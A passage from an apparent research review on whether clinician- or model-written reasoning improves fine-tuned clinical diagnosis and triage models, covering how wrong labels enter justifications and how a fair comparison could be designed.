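The explanations didn't look bad. A clinical expert rated a sample highly for accuracy and for sticking to the record. But the model that wrote them had seen the correct label first, so each one argued for a known outcome. At test time, the fine-tuned model had to write such an argument before it knew the outcome, then base its prediction on it. When the team reversed the order, so that the model gave its prediction first and the same explanation afterwards, most of the damage disappeared:

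| Model | Labels only | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite results. The models that wrote reasoning for MERLIN-DDx did not see the answer, although the program later used the answer to choose what to keep. Admission notes also contain findings that point towards a diagnosis, whereas scattered old codes may not support any real inference from a person's history to dementia. Because most of the coding answers failed the check, about 60% of the coding examples in the "with reasoning" version contained no reasoning.

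Both studies used reasoning written by models, whereas *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) used reasons that nurses recorded during calls to a health advice line in Alberta, Canada. A model had to read the nurse's note and choose one of 12 recommendations, from home care to going to an emergency department at once. A very small model (77 million parameters) trained with labels alone on 12% of the data had a macro-F1 of 48.8.

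| Training method | Model-written reasons | Nurses' reasons | Nurses' reasons, tidied by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling Step-by-Step, an existing method | 49.7 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Reason2Decide | 50.1 | 50.8 | 51.1 |

These differences are small, and scores varied by up to two points between repeated runs, so the table doesn't establish that either source of reasons is better. All versions of Reason2Decide were also trained on model-written reasons first, which makes the two sources harder to compare. The nurses' brief reasons mostly state which guideline entry applied, such as an earache with moderate pain despite treatment, and don't discuss alternatives. In both methods, the model predicts the recommendation without first writing an explanation, the arrangement that did no harm in Su and colleagues' study.

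### How wrong labels get into the reasoning

Hasan and colleagues produced the model-written reasons by giving a language model the note and the nurse's recommendation and asking it to explain the choice. If the nurse had wrongly recommended home care, the model would presumably have found something in the note to support that, such as a normal temperature. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model that writes the reasoning is given the correct disease but must not name it until the end. For one version of the training data, a program deletes phrases that reveal the known answer. The remaining reasoning still reflects hindsight, because the model chose its evidence to fit that answer.

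The alternative is to hide the label and keep only the reasoning that ends in it, as in the warfarin example. Suppose a developer has 100 cases, and 10 of the labels are wrong. On each attempt the model reaches the true answer 80% of the time, and on a mislabelled case it lands on the recorded wrong answer 10% of the time. If attempts are independent, these are the expected results, rounded to whole cases:

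| Method | Cases with reasoning | Cases with reasoning for a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the label and justifies it | 100 | 10 |
| Label hidden, one attempt | 73 | 1 |
| Label hidden, up to 10 attempts | 97 | 7 |
| Label hidden, up to 30 attempts | 100 | 10 |

With one attempt, the filter removes wrong labels fairly well, since only 1 of the 73 surviving cases has reasoning that supports a wrong label. But it also discards 8 correct chains of reasoning from the 10 mislabelled cases, which could have revealed the label errors. If those errors share a cause, such as nurses overlooking blood thinners, the surviving data will have few examples of how to handle it. And if the developer keeps the 27 rejected cases with only their labels, as Frick and colleagues do when reasoning fails the check, the other 9 wrong labels go back into training.

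The filter's protection against wrong labels disappears as the number of attempts grows, because each attempt gives the model another chance to match the label, even when the label is wrong. With 30 attempts, the filter does no better than showing the model the label. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that strongly favours the right answer may never produce the wrong one, so the protection would probably decline more slowly in practice.

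Frick and colleagues drew 30 candidates in each round and allowed up to four rounds. When a clinician reviewed 350 of their cases, the diagnosis the clinician confirmed matched the reference in only 77%. Some mismatches are not label errors, because the clinician had to choose from a fixed list that lacked the right diagnosis in 11% of cases. Still, the filter must have rejected some sound reasoning. At the coding stage, the pipeline also overwrote the model's answer with the recorded codes in over 99% of the accepted cases, and 34% to 40% of the reasons for individual codes became placeholders.

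It is safer to check the labels before adding reasoning to them. *EarlyDx* has explanations only for diagnoses that its language-model check found fully or partly supported, and four clinicians re-audited that check. This check should remove labels that nothing in the record supports, but a wrong label with some supporting evidence could still pass and receive an explanation.

Wrong labels also affect few-shot prompts, though on a smaller scale. If 10% of labels are wrong, five randomly chosen examples will include at least one wrong label 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A clinician can check five examples in an afternoon, so there is little reason to leave them unchecked.

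### A fair test

To find out whether reasoning adds anything, researchers would need to change the reasoning and nothing else. (Ye and colleagues did the reverse in their reward experiment, where they changed only the labels.) They would start by dividing the patients, not the records, so that nobody appears in both the examples and the test. Clinicians would then label the test records without seeing the old labels, and check the training labels too. Every version of the model would get the same records and the same labels:

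- labels only
- labels with reasoning that clinicians wrote before they knew the outcome
- labels with reasoning that a model wrote

Given Su and colleagues' results, each kind of reasoning should come before the label in one version and after it in another. The few-shot test would use the same three kinds of example. Researchers should also repeat each training run several times and put the same effort into tuning every version.

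An experiment that varies reasoning annotations can easily change the labels too. *CARF* (2026), a project on screening scientific papers, compares training on labels alone, on a model's reasoning, and on reasoning with expert feedback. The second version uses the model's own decisions as labels, while the third uses decisions that reviewers verified, so a difference between their results could come from the labels or the reasoning.

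The test set would have to be fairly large. If one version is right and the other wrong on 15% of records, researchers would need about 1,300 test records for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of 3 percentage points. With 500 records, they would have that chance only if the difference were at least about 5 points.

Existing studies have carried out parts of this design:

| Study | Records | Labels-only version | Clinicians' reasoning | Model's reasoning | Source of test labels |
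|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | MIMIC-IV notes | Yes | No | Yes | Discharge codes |
| Su and colleagues | Coded health histories | Yes | No | Yes | Recorded diagnosis codes |
| Hasan and colleagues | Telephone triage notes | Yes | Brief reasons from nurses | Yes | Nurses' recommendations |
| MedCaseReasoning | Published case reports | No | Yes | No | Diagnosis in the report |

None of the four scored its models against new labels that clinicians assigned from the records. *EarlyDx* comes closer, since its model rankings stayed the same under a stricter set of clinician-confirmed labels. It also keeps all of a patient's visits on one side of the split.

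Fine-tuning on clinicians' reasoning from hospital notes would require far more annotation than anyone has published, but researchers could already test the use of such reasoning in few-shot prompts. They could use five of DiReCT's 511 notes as examples, with and without the physicians' reasoning, and test a model on the remaining notes, excluding any from the same patients. They would first have to decide how to handle the 73 notes that contain added evidence.
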